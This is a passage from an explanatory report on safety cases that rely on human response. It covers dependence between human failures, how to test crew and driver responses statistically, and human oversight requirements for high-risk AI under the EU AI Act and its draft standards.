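Here *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. THERP sets it at 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. Yang and Park found no documented basis for these values. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

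Yang and Park rearranged the equation to calculate *a* from the students' errors. In their eight example pairs of actions, *a* ranged from about 20% to 100%. These results are preliminary and probably exaggerate the dependence. Each figure rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the examples include no pair without a joint failure. The results also concern two successive actions by one person. Still, they suggest that a default of "low" dependence, at 5%, needs some justification.

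The planted commands at Anthropic provide a larger sample, with software as the first checker. Testers approved 86.4% of all the dangerous commands, but 94.8% of those that the automatic check had missed. Putting these figures into the equation gives:

*a* = (0.948 − 0.864) ÷ (1 − 0.864) ≈ 0.6

That is above THERP's "high" level of dependence, presumably because some commands look harmless to both the person and the program.

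*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) attributes dependence between human failures mainly to a shared misunderstanding. If an operator understands the situation but presses the wrong button, the next step is no more likely to go wrong. If the operator has misread the situation, later actions based on that misreading are likely to be wrong too, and a colleague who hears the same explanation may adopt it. New information can correct the misunderstanding, but only if people do not explain it away. A change of shift or a long delay may help but does not guarantee independence, because an organisation's habits of thought can persist through both. The NRC has since developed a similar model, in which the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for later actions.

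At Milford Haven, both operators could see a display that showed the valve as open. A third person reading the same display would have added little, but someone sent to look at the valve could have found it shut. The same reasoning applies to the two-person check in Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act.

Whaley and Kelly also argue that analysts applying SPAR-H to whole tasks should assume independence unless there is a compelling reason not to. Under THERP, by contrast, analysts of small steps have to justify independence. Whaley and Kelly's advice suits an investigation of a past event, in which the analyst can find out why the first person failed. They acknowledge that analysts building a general model of a plant are unlikely to have such information. The writer of a safety case usually lacks it too, so it is more prudent to assume some dependence until there is evidence against it.

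### Whether to use a number at all

Critics think that such figures make guesses look like measurements. Cook and colleagues write that human reliability analysis can support only "very weak claims" about people doing the hard tasks that automation leaves to them. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who objects that engineers treat people as if they failed at random, like hardware. A worn valve may fail on any day, but an operator with a misleading display will tend to make the same mistake every time. If so, the average of 0.1 may not apply to any particular emergency, because the operator might be nearly certain to succeed in most of them and nearly certain to fail in one.

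Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that estimates of the likelihood of human error are often too optimistic, and that this is hard to correct without operational data. They also doubt that analysts foresee the combinations that cause accidents. In February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 crashed while approaching Amsterdam after the captain's radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a false reading. The crew knew about the fault but did not realise that the altimeter also fed the autothrottle, which cut the engine power too far. The cockpit showed the same message it would have shown if the autothrottle had been behaving as the crew expected. The airline and Boeing both knew that these altimeters failed, but Boeing had judged that this was not a safety hazard. A precise probability of pilot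 error would not have helped, because nobody had included this sequence of events in the analysis.

Feary and Roth say probabilistic analysis has played a significant part in making dangerous industries safer, but they want analysts to describe the circumstances better before assigning numbers. Hussey and Atchison also support a limited use of probabilities. They would calculate the risk from operator error only where accurate failure rates exist, and otherwise judge it from the conditions that affect performance. They note that THERP and similar methods work well for slips and the choice of a wrong procedure. The methods work less well for decisions in situations where people know no rule, and safety arguments often depend on people getting those decisions right.

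Defenders of the method reply that a safety argument that states no probability of human failure still assumes one. "The operator will shut the valve" amounts to a failure probability of zero, as does the FAA's credit for crew action. Few people would sign a fault tree that contained that zero. If the analyst writes 0.1 instead, a reviewer can ask where the figure came from and what happens if it is 0.5. The method also makes the analyst examine the time, the display and the training one by one, which may be more useful than the resulting number.

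The defenders are right that the assumption should be visible, and the critics are right that the estimate may be off by a factor of ten. Both points favour working backwards from the limit. Suppose the company that owns the vessel tolerates one burst in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 per year. With the same relief valve, the highest acceptable probability of operator failure is:

0.0002 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.2

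The SPAR-H estimate for the operator with the poor display was also about 0.2. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten cannot show that the operator's error rate is below that limit, so the company needs either a better safeguard or much better evidence. If it tolerated 0.002 per year instead, the vessel would meet that target even if the operator always failed, and the company would not need to establish the operator's error rate.

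## Testing the assumption, and what to do when it fails

A team that needs better evidence than an estimate can present ordinary users with the failure and count how many respond in time. EASA looked at functional hazard assessments, in which an aircraft manufacturer lists the ways each function can fail and rates how severe each failure would be. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, it wrote that most manufacturers "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that their assumptions about crews are valid.

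EASA proposed a documented method that produces traceable evidence and focuses on failures whose rating depends on the crew. EASA's *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) lists the final version, *Flight Crew Human Factors Assumptions in Aircraft and System Safety Assessments*, as published on 10 May 2023. Such memoranda are guidance and do not bind manufacturers.

### Choosing which responses to test

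No manufacturer can test every failure with real crews. GAMA suggests that safety engineers tell the human factors specialists which ratings depend on pilots' responses, and that the specialists feed their test results back into the hazard assessment.

GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a way to find the crew errors that matter most. The team goes through the crew's tasks and identifies how a pilot might get each one wrong. It then rates the severity of each error twice, first with nothing to prevent or correct it and then with the aircraft's protections in place. An error that drops from catastrophic to major needs the closest examination, because it would be catastrophic without those protections.

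A protection counts only if it is available, works in the time the crew has without requiring exceptional skill or alertness, and leads to the milder outcome the team claims. Availability is easy to overlook, but airlines may fly with certain equipment out of order. A guard over a switch makes an error less likely but no less harmful, so GAMA does not let it lower the severity.

GAMA recommends analysing one error at a time, which keeps the work manageable. Accidents often involve several errors and alarms together, so a trial has to cover those combinations.

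### What a valid trial needs

The participants should resemble the people the safety argument relies on. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) suggests airline pilots as the first choice for certification tests and the manufacturer's development test pilots as the last. Nobody who helped design the system or write the test should take part. The sample should include both captains and first officers, and both pilots with close to the minimum flight hours and pilots with more than 3,000. Where practicable, it should also include people from two or three regions or language backgrounds. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to revise its policies so that manufacturers' operational evaluations use airline pilots with varying experience.

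For the invented lane-keeping car, the team would recruit people who drive such cars, including new and elderly drivers, but not its own engineers. Drivers' attention falls over the first weeks with a system, so the team would choose people who have already used the car for a month.

Test participants must not know that a fault is coming. After US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines to a bird strike in January 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, the NTSB had pilots who knew the scenario in advance try to reach a runway in a simulator. In 8 of the 15 usable runs, the pilots turned towards an airport immediately and landed successfully. Only one run included a 35-second delay to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and in that run the landing failed. One run is too few to estimate the odds, but it shows why pilots who know the scenario are a poor guide to how pilots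 respond to an unexpected fault.

When a test depends on surprise, each participant can give only one useful result, because anyone who has met one fault will expect another. GAMA also warns that repeated emergencies may tire pilots, undermine their confidence and teach them responses that are wrong for the aircraft they normally fly. If the test concerns only one pilot's response, the researchers may brief the other pilot to follow a script, though this removes the help that an unscripted colleague might give.

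GAMA wants pilots to have enough training before the test that poor results do not come from ignorance of the equipment, but not so much emphasis on one alarm that they expect it. This suits a test of the cockpit's design. A trial for a safety argument should also include pilots who last practised the procedure many months ago.

The researchers should introduce the original fault and let its effects follow. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the false sensor reading, so they left out the other alarms that reading would cause. In the lane-keeping car, the team would feed the system a false position for the lane markings. If the real fault would not trigger the chime, drivers in the trial should not hear it.

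Testing the assumption requires equipment that behaves like the finished product. Aviation guidance distinguishes evaluations, which may use mock-ups, from tests, which use the actual system in its final form. GAMA recommends bringing in representative pilots at the mock-up stage, when the design is still easy to change. But a mock-up that lacks many of the alarms cannot support the final claim that people will respond in time.

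The workload should also be realistic. It is better to test a driver after an hour on a motorway, with passengers talking and a junction coming up, than two minutes into the journey. A trial with a plant operator might take place on a night shift with usual staffing. If two pilots work together, GAMA prefers them to come from the same airline, so that differences between companies' procedures do not distort the result.

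Before testing begins, the team should write down which events start and stop the timing, the deadline, the number of participants and the result that counts as a pass. It should also decide which results it may discard, such as those from a run in which the simulator broke down.

### How many people to test

Twenty successes out of 20 sound convincing, but they are weak evidence for a success rate of 99%. If each person succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* people succeed is *pⁿ*. To find the lowest success rate that the trial supports with 95% confidence, the analyst sets this chance to 5%:

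*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 people, *p* is about 0.86. If fewer than 86% of all users could cope, all 20 would succeed in fewer than one test in 20.

| Result of the trial | Success rate it supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | At least 37% |
| 5 out of 5 | At least 55% |
| 20 out of 20 | At least 86% |
| 29 out of 29 | At least 90% |
| 45 out of 46 | At least 90% |
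| 299 out of 299 | At least 99% |
| 472 out of 473 | At least 99% |

The calculation assumes independent results from a representative sample. Testing 10 people three times each does not give the same evidence as testing 30 people once each.

GAMA advises three to five crews for a certification test, in line with EASA's guidance. If one crew in five would mishandle a failure, a test with five crews has a 67% chance of including at least one of them. If one crew in 100 would mishandle it, the chance is 5%. Such a test can therefore reveal common problems but cannot establish that nearly all crews will cope. GAMA says that human factors tests do not aim to produce statistics on the probability of crew error.

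To demonstrate 99% by counting alone, a manufacturer would need 299 two-pilot crews, or about 600 airline pilots, to test the response to a single failure. That is hardly practical, so the manufacturer will usually have to claim less. A wide time margin also helps. If the slowest of 20 crews took 5 seconds and had 60 available, the result would be more persuasive than the count alone suggests. But the result still could not rule out that one crew in 50 would misread the fault and never respond correctly.

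Even a good design can fail a small trial. If 95% of drivers can cope, the chance that 29 out of 29 succeed is only about 23%. A team that expects a few failures should plan a larger trial and decide in advance how many it will accept. Otherwise it may be tempted to repeat the small trial until it gets a clean result. A car that only 89% of drivers can handle has about a 3% chance of passing one trial of 29 people. If the team runs five trials and reports only the best, the chance rises to about 16%.

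### The result for the lane-keeping car

Suppose the lane-keeping team tests 100 drivers and 68 bring the car back into its lane within 4 seconds. Allowing for chance, the true share could plausibly be as high as 76%, still well below the 90% needed for C2. The claimed class C1 becomes C3, the total rises from 8 to 10, and the requirement returns to level D.

The team should then find out why the other 32 drivers were late. Suppose 12 did not notice the fault, 15 mistook the pull on the wheel for a crosswind, and 5 turned too far and needed more time to recover. A clear warning might help the first 27 but would not help the other 5. Even if it worked on all 27, only 95% of drivers would respond in time, which supports C2 and level C at best.

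### Choices when the claim fails

| Choice | In the lane-keeping car | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic protection | A second sensor exposes the fault and the steering function switches off | Extra hardware, and false alarms that switch off a healthy system |
| Limited authority | A weaker motor doubles the time the car takes to reach the next lane | Poorer lane-keeping in tight bends |
| Earlier warning | A distinctive alarm sounds as soon as the car detects a fault | False alarms, and continued dependence on the driver |
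| Fallback to a safe state | A separate system keeps the car in its lane while it slows to a stop | A backup for steering and braking, and the danger of stopping in traffic |
| Narrower conditions of use | The system works only on slower roads | A less useful product |
| Smaller credit | The team claims C3 and develops the steering to level D | More development work, and perhaps new parts |

These choices can create new assumptions about the driver. If a second sensor switches lane centring off, the driver suddenly has to steer without help. The team needs to test that response too, because Becker and colleagues rated the unexpected loss of lane centring at level D for a disengaged driver. The second sensor would help the car meet level D, but it would not lower the rating, because the rating does not take internal safety mechanisms into account.

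A weaker motor changes the hazard, so the team would have to repeat the trial with the new motor. The response times calculated earlier came from a stronger pull on the wheel, and drivers may take longer to notice a gentle drift, as pilots did with a slow roll. If the earlier times still applied, 95% of drivers would respond within 8 seconds, which would support C2. Limited authority can also mean limited permissions, as with an AI agent that cannot delete files on a shared server.

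A restriction on use works best when the machine enforces it. If the car switches the function off above 60 km/h, the team can leave faster roads out of the safety argument. A restriction that appears only in the manual still depends on the driver. More training also depends on the driver, and its effect fades, so a team that relies on training should test people again some months later.

Protection against one error can also prevent a necessary action. The FAA, quoted by GAMA, gives the example of engine shutdown controls. If these have too many guards and interlocks, a pilot might not be able to shut down an engine in time in an emergency. A team that adds automatic protection should therefore test whether people can still override it when it is wrong.

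Some authorities do not let a safety argument rely on human response to prevent the worst outcomes. The FAA excluded it for catastrophic hazards on the 737-7, and British nuclear guidance excludes it for about the first 30 minutes of a serious fault. In both cases, the designer has to provide protection that works without the person, even if people respond in time during trials.

GAMA recommends a different limit for errors that pilots make in normal operation. With all protections in place, the effect of such an error should be no worse than major. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to add protection or show that the design makes the error too unlikely to be reasonably expected in service. GAMA sets no such limit for errors in responding to a failure, because the failure may be hazardous by itself. The limit would therefore not apply to an assumption like the one Boeing made about MCAS.

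### Monitoring the claim in service

A trial samples users' behaviour at one moment, but the users and their habits will change. GAMA recommends that manufacturers send training organisations and operators a summary of what the hazard assessment assumes about pilots. Airlines could then watch for early signs that the assumptions are wrong.

EASA's *Analysis of occurrence reports and determination of possible unsafe conditions* (2023), a consultation draft, sets out what a manufacturer should do when it receives a report of an event in service. The manufacturer should compare what the crew did with what it had assumed at certification. If they differ, it should look for the cause in the design, procedures, training or a combination of these. It should then assess how badly the same event could have ended in other foreseeable circumstances, such as worse weather or a second fault. EASA published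 the final memorandum in August 2024.

Under this method, a flight that ends safely can still disprove an assumption. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew landed safely but did not stop the first MCAS movement within 4 seconds. That would have been enough to question the rating. The next flight crashed before anyone could finish analysing what had happened, so monitoring after an event cannot replace testing before it. But more than four months passed between the Lion Air crash and the Ethiopian crash.

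The draft also covers events in airlines' training simulators, which could reveal a problem before it occurs in flight. The analyst has to allow for how realistic the simulator was and whether the pilots expected the fault.

The records to collect depend on the system, and each kind can mislead.

| Record | What the analyst can learn | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | Which signals people misunderstood, and what they tried | People report only some events, and may not know how late they were |
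| Alarm response logs | The time from the alarm to the correct action | Pressing "acknowledge" silences the alarm but may fix nothing |
| Takeover records | How soon a driver took control after a request, and how well the driver then steered | Planned takeovers mixed in with surprises make drivers look quicker |

The analyst needs to know how many times people had to respond, as well as how many times they failed. Ten late responses in 20 emergencies are much worse than ten in 10,000. GAMA points out that a lack of reports proves little, because an error may have happened without anyone recording it properly. GAMA also recommends studying incidents in other manufacturers' aircraft that use a similar system.

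The safety case should state in advance which result will reopen it. Suppose a team claims that 1% of drivers will respond too late, and the cars record 50 real faults in the first year. If the claim were true, there would be only about a 1.4% chance of three or more late responses. The team could therefore investigate every late response and withdraw the credit taken for driver response if there are three among the first 50. Where a late response could kill many people, a single one should be enough to reopen the safety case.

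A very rare fault may produce no responses to count for years, but the team can still check the conditions its claim depends on. If the claim covers drivers with both hands on the wheel, and the cars' sensors show that a quarter of drivers take their hands off, the team has reason to reopen the argument before any fault occurs. A plant manager might track how many alarms sound per hour or how many night shifts are missing an operator.

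EASA treats human performance differently from equipment failure when it decides whether an aircraft is unsafe. A manufacturer can normally argue that a dangerous event is improbable enough to meet the certification limit. In EASA's draft, that argument does not apply to events caused by human performance, because calculating their probability is usually not feasible. The manufacturer must instead show that its means of preventing, detecting and managing the problem are robust enough to make the event unlikely. If they are not, EASA can order a change to the design, the manual or the training material.

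### When people rescue the system

Accident reports are a biased sample, because an emergency that a crew handles well seldom leads to a major investigation. The late and mistaken responses they describe therefore don't show, on their own, that safety would improve if people had less to do. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* acknowledges that even healthy, alert and well-trained pilots make errors, and that most of these do no significant harm or are noticed in the normal course of events. It adds that crew performance and error were significant factors in a majority of accidents to large airliners.

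Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to estimate the other side of the account in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Between 2007 and 2016, the world's airlines made about 244 million jet flights and had 388 accidents. Earlier observations in cockpits suggested that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, the comparison is:

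- malfunctions that pilots managed: 244 million × 0.2 ≈ 49 million
- accidents involving human error: 388 × 0.8 ≈ 310

Pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions for each of the 310 accidents to which human error contributed. This ratio is a useful corrective, but it does not show how many accidents pilots prevented, because many malfunctions are minor and some would have done no harm if the pilots had ignored them. Nobody knows what share would otherwise have ended in an accident. If it was one in 10,000, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents. If it was one in a million, they prevented about 49, far fewer than those 310.

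Individual rescues are better evidence that people can do things designers did not plan for. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. Without them, the pilots could not move the control surfaces. Designers had considered losing all three systems so improbable that there was no procedure for it. With help from an instructor who happened to be a passenger, the crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft crashed as it reached the runway at Sioux City, but more than 180 of the 296 people on board survived.

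The NTSB later studied the landing in a simulator and concluded that crews could not practically train for it. Steering by engine thrust saved lives on that flight, but a safety case could not list it as a protection against the loss of all hydraulics because there was no basis for expecting the next crew to succeed.

Such cases do give designers a reason to provide people with independent information and controls that still work after an automatic system fails. They also matter when a company proposes to remove the person altogether. The company may be able to show that its automation avoids many ordinary human errors, but it will overstate the benefit unless it subtracts the accidents that a person would have prevented.

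Everyday operating records can sometimes justify taking credit for a specific human response. Suppose airlines have complete records of 3,000 crews who faced the same hydraulic pump failure without warning, and every crew dealt with it in time. With 95% confidence, the success rate is at least 99.9%. No affordable simulator trial could match that result. A manufacturer could reasonably use this evidence to claim credit for an aircraft with the same pump, alarms and procedure. The 49 million managed malfunctions could not support a similar claim for a new function such as MCAS, because none of those crews had faced an MCAS failure.

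## Human oversight as a risk control under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires human oversight for every high-risk AI system. The provider, the company or public body that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can monitor, overrule and stop it. Boeing could have designed MCAS so that safety hardly depended on the pilots' reactions, but a provider of high-risk AI is not allowed to leave out the human overseer. The provider must still judge how much the overseer reduces the risk, and the Act gives no figure for this.

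### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, deciding on public benefits or identifying people at a distance by their faces. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an independent body.

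The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the necessary authorities. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with the Act's oversight rules yet.

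| System | Where its oversight rules come from | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the invented benefits office | The AI Act directly (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in an insulin pump | The AI Act directly (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety function in a factory machine | The Machinery Regulation (Annex I, Section B) | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in an airliner or a car | Aviation and vehicle law (Annex I, Section B) | When those laws change |

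Products in Section A of Annex I must meet the Act's requirements directly, while those in Section B fall under the law of their own sector. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, this in practice exempts machinery from the Act's technical obligations. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

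The amendment's recitals list what the Commission has to carry over, including the articles on risk management and human oversight but not Article 26, which requires the organisation using the system to appoint competent overseers. A safety case for an AI-controlled press should therefore not cite Article 26 as the reason its operator will be competent.

Airliners and cars were in Section B from the start, so Article 14 would not directly bind the maker of a 737 or of the hypothetical lane-keeping car. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors.

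Medical devices remain in Section A, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those areas. A maker of insulin pumps should check what the Commission decides before finalizing its safety case.

Some products will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the starting date may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys a pump in 2030 therefore can't assume that anyone has assessed the pump's human oversight under the Act.

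### The order of measures in Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system exists. The current text, *Article 9* on the European Commission's AI Act website, sets out the order in which to choose measures. The examples here come from a benefits office where AI recommends which applications to refuse.

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. For example, a second program could read each payslip independently.
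2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. The system could hold every refusal until a caseworker approves it.
3. Give the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, the information it needs and, where appropriate, training. The provider could warn the office that the AI often misreads handwriting.

The order of risk measures in Article 9 resembles the one safety engineers use, but it is coarser. An automatic cut-off and an approval button both fit its second step, so a provider could follow the order and still choose the approval button, the weaker of the two.

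This list does not name human oversight. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. So if a second program could feasibly catch misread payslips, the provider is not allowed to leave those errors to the caseworker.

After these measures, the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. If that judgement may depend on the overseer, the provider can apply the removal test by estimating how much harm would occur if caseworkers approved everything.

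Article 9 also requires providers to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in that section of the Act, including human oversight. This requirement is the strongest legal basis for demanding a trial with real overseers.

However, the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the benefits office gives each caseworker 60 refusals a day to review, the provider could argue that the resulting mistakes are a staffing problem that falls outside its risk management.

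### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* begins with a general duty to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. It then lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The items correspond closely to the steps in a human response.

| Link | What the provider must make possible |
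|---|---|
| Signal and noticing | Monitoring the system and detecting anomalies and malfunctions |
| Diagnosis | Understanding what the system can and cannot do, and interpreting its output correctly |
| Decision | Remaining aware of automation bias, and deciding not to use the system or its output |
| Action | Overriding or reversing the output, or pressing a stop button |
| Effect on the system | A halt in a safe state |

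Article 14 does not mention time. A provider could install a stop button, explain it well and train people to use it, even if the harm would be complete before anyone could reach it. Such oversight would be hard to call effective, and the article also requires measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. But the provider has to infer from these requirements that people need enough time to respond.

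The provider can either build oversight measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build an approval screen that blocks a refusal until a caseworker has opened the applicant's documents, or it could specify a rule that caseworkers should read the documents and leave the deployer to implement it.

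The built-in measure is much easier to support in a safety argument. The provider can test the approval screen once and expect it to work the same way in every office, although a person can open a document without reading it. The effect of the rule depends on how each office manages its staff.

### What the deployer has to do

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), by a German association for electrical and information technology, describes the split as design and information duties for the provider and operational duties for the deployer. Article 26 contains the deployer's side, and the 2026 amendment left it unchanged. The deployer must:

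- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

The "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but Article 26 sets no maximum workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

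The provider must test its system but may not know how many cases each overseer will handle, and the deployer, which does know, has no explicit duty to test whether people can catch errors with that workload.

A provider can narrow the gap through its instructions for use, which deployers have to follow. For example, if the provider's evidence depends on 10-minute reviews, the instructions should limit each caseworker to reviewing 36 refusals in a six-hour day, and the software could enforce the limit by assigning no more. The deployer can use the logs to check whether reviews are getting shorter.

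The amendment also weakened a related duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An office that complies with Article 4 may have given everyone an hour's general course on AI. Compliance therefore does not show that a caseworker can recognise a misread payslip, which is the kind of competence Article 26 concerns.

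### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover checks that a person is who they claim to be, such as unlocking a phone.

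The check addresses a weakness of the technology. A program that searches a million photographs for the closest match tends to return someone who looks like the person sought, even when that person is not in the database. Both reviewers then have to tell two similar faces apart, and because they are looking at the same two pictures, they may well make the same mistake.

The law is unclear about how independent the two people must be. According to the Act's recitals, they may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications. A safety case that relies on the second reviewer should report whether that person sees the first reviewer's answer, and how many false matches the second reviewer rejects after the first has accepted them.

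The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the most important uses of the technology, and a false match there can lead to an arrest. A police force that relies on the exception has to identify the law that provides it, and may take credit for a second reviewer in its safety case only if it uses one anyway.

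### What the draft standards add

Articles 9 and 14 are brief, and the EU expects technical standards to supply the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, but only once the Official Journal of the EU has listed the standard. Before listing, the European Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. Two drafts from the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, matter most for human oversight.

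The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, appeared in May 2026 and includes a clause called "Hierarchy of risk control". According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. Two providers of similar systems could therefore set different limits and both follow the standard. Civil aviation, by contrast, has a common limit for each class of failure.

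The same draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse to include unintentional misuse and the foreseeable behaviour of all relevant types of user. If a caseworker approves refusals without reading them, that arguably fits the definition. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse, so the provider could not then assume that caseworkers will follow the instructions.

The other draft, prEN 18229-3, deals entirely with human oversight. Older documents refer to prEN 18229-1, which covered logging, transparency and oversight together. A July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) shows that the committee has since divided it into three parts. The contents page in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), by Germany's national standards body, DIN, has several clause titles that match familiar questions about human responses.

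| Clause title in prEN 18229-3 | Related question in a safety argument |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Is the time available longer than the time needed? |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What prevents harm if nobody can act fast enough? |
| Overload and conflict | Can the overseer deal with everything that arrives at once? |
| Limitations on residual risk | How much risk may the provider leave to the deployer's measures? |
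| Testing for automation bias | How often do overseers follow a wrong output? |
| Manual reviewer independence mechanisms | Will two reviewers make the same mistake? |

The questions in the right-hand column come from safety engineering, not from the draft. A clause on reaction time could require trials with representative users or only a written estimate, and its title fits either. The titles do show that the committee considered time, workload and cases where intervention is impossible, none of which Article 14 mentions. Providers who want to prepare can buy the draft from DIN, which sells it from €105.20.

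The draft also divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A provider should decide early which it is claiming, because each needs different evidence. Retrospective review, for example, can reveal a pattern of wrongful refusals only after some have happened.

Providers may not have long to use the finished standards. The public enquiry on the oversight draft ran until 7 October 2026, and DIN's entry for the draft records no result. On 21 October, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date, listed only one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published. The others were still in development, after CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

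iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date for the risk management standard. That is about eight months before the first high-risk rules apply, and the Commission's review has to fit into those months as well.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have introduced an exceptional procedure for AI standards that makes a weak clause harder to correct. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, after a positive enquiry, the two bodies can skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. If they do this with prEN 18229-3, a comment that its testing clause is too lenient would not affect the first edition.

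Outsiders also have trouble following the development of EU standards for AI. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

### Whether the law requires evidence that oversight works

Some critics doubt that lawmakers should rely on human oversight at all. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 policies, compared them with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people were largely unable to do what the policies expected of them. Requiring oversight could then make matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed software and someone to blame when the software fails.

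Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine that case before the agency goes ahead. As in a safety case, the burden of proof would fall on whoever claims that the oversight reduces risk.

Research on how well people catch AI errors mostly supports Green's main finding, though the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County was an exception. The evidence therefore supports testing each oversight arrangement more than concluding that oversight fails in general.

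Laux and Ruschemeier make a narrower criticism in their legal analysis. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. They argue that this does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. In the benefits office, a caseworker who knows about automation bias may still follow wrong recommendations, because the provider's design has the "confirm" button already highlighted and the office's workload means the next case is due in 6 minutes.

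They question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, instead of requiring awareness of it. They also suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on it. A clause on testing for automation bias could be a step in that direction if it requires providers to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs.

Defenders of the Act can reply that awareness of automation bias is only one of the items listed in Article 14. The article's general duty is to make *effective* oversight possible, and a highlighted button that leads people to approve errors counts against compliance. Article 9 also requires providers to test for compliance and reduce residual risk to an acceptable level. Together, the two articles do not let a provider count an overseer as a control merely because someone has been given the role and told about automation bias.

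That is a good reading of the law, but enforcement may fall short of it. A system can comply if people are able to oversee it effectively, even if tired staff in a busy office do not. The provider chooses the thresholds for its own tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For most uses in Annex III, it also assesses its own compliance before putting the system on the market, with no independent body involved. An authority might not look at the evidence until something has gone wrong.

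Much will depend on what the authorities accept as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points to the draft European standards and to ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard also in development, as future guides for testing. An inspector could treat Article 14 as a checklist and confirm that there is a stop button, that the manual explains the system's limits, and that the training mentions automation bias. A provider could pass every item without anyone having measured whether overseers catch errors.

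### What a provider of an insulin pump would have to show

A practical guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) applies Article 14 to a smart insulin pump. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it for the 2026 amendment. In the example, the AI proposes a patient's next dose, and a doctor approves or adjusts it using blood values the system has collected. The patient then refills the pump with that amount and takes the dose.

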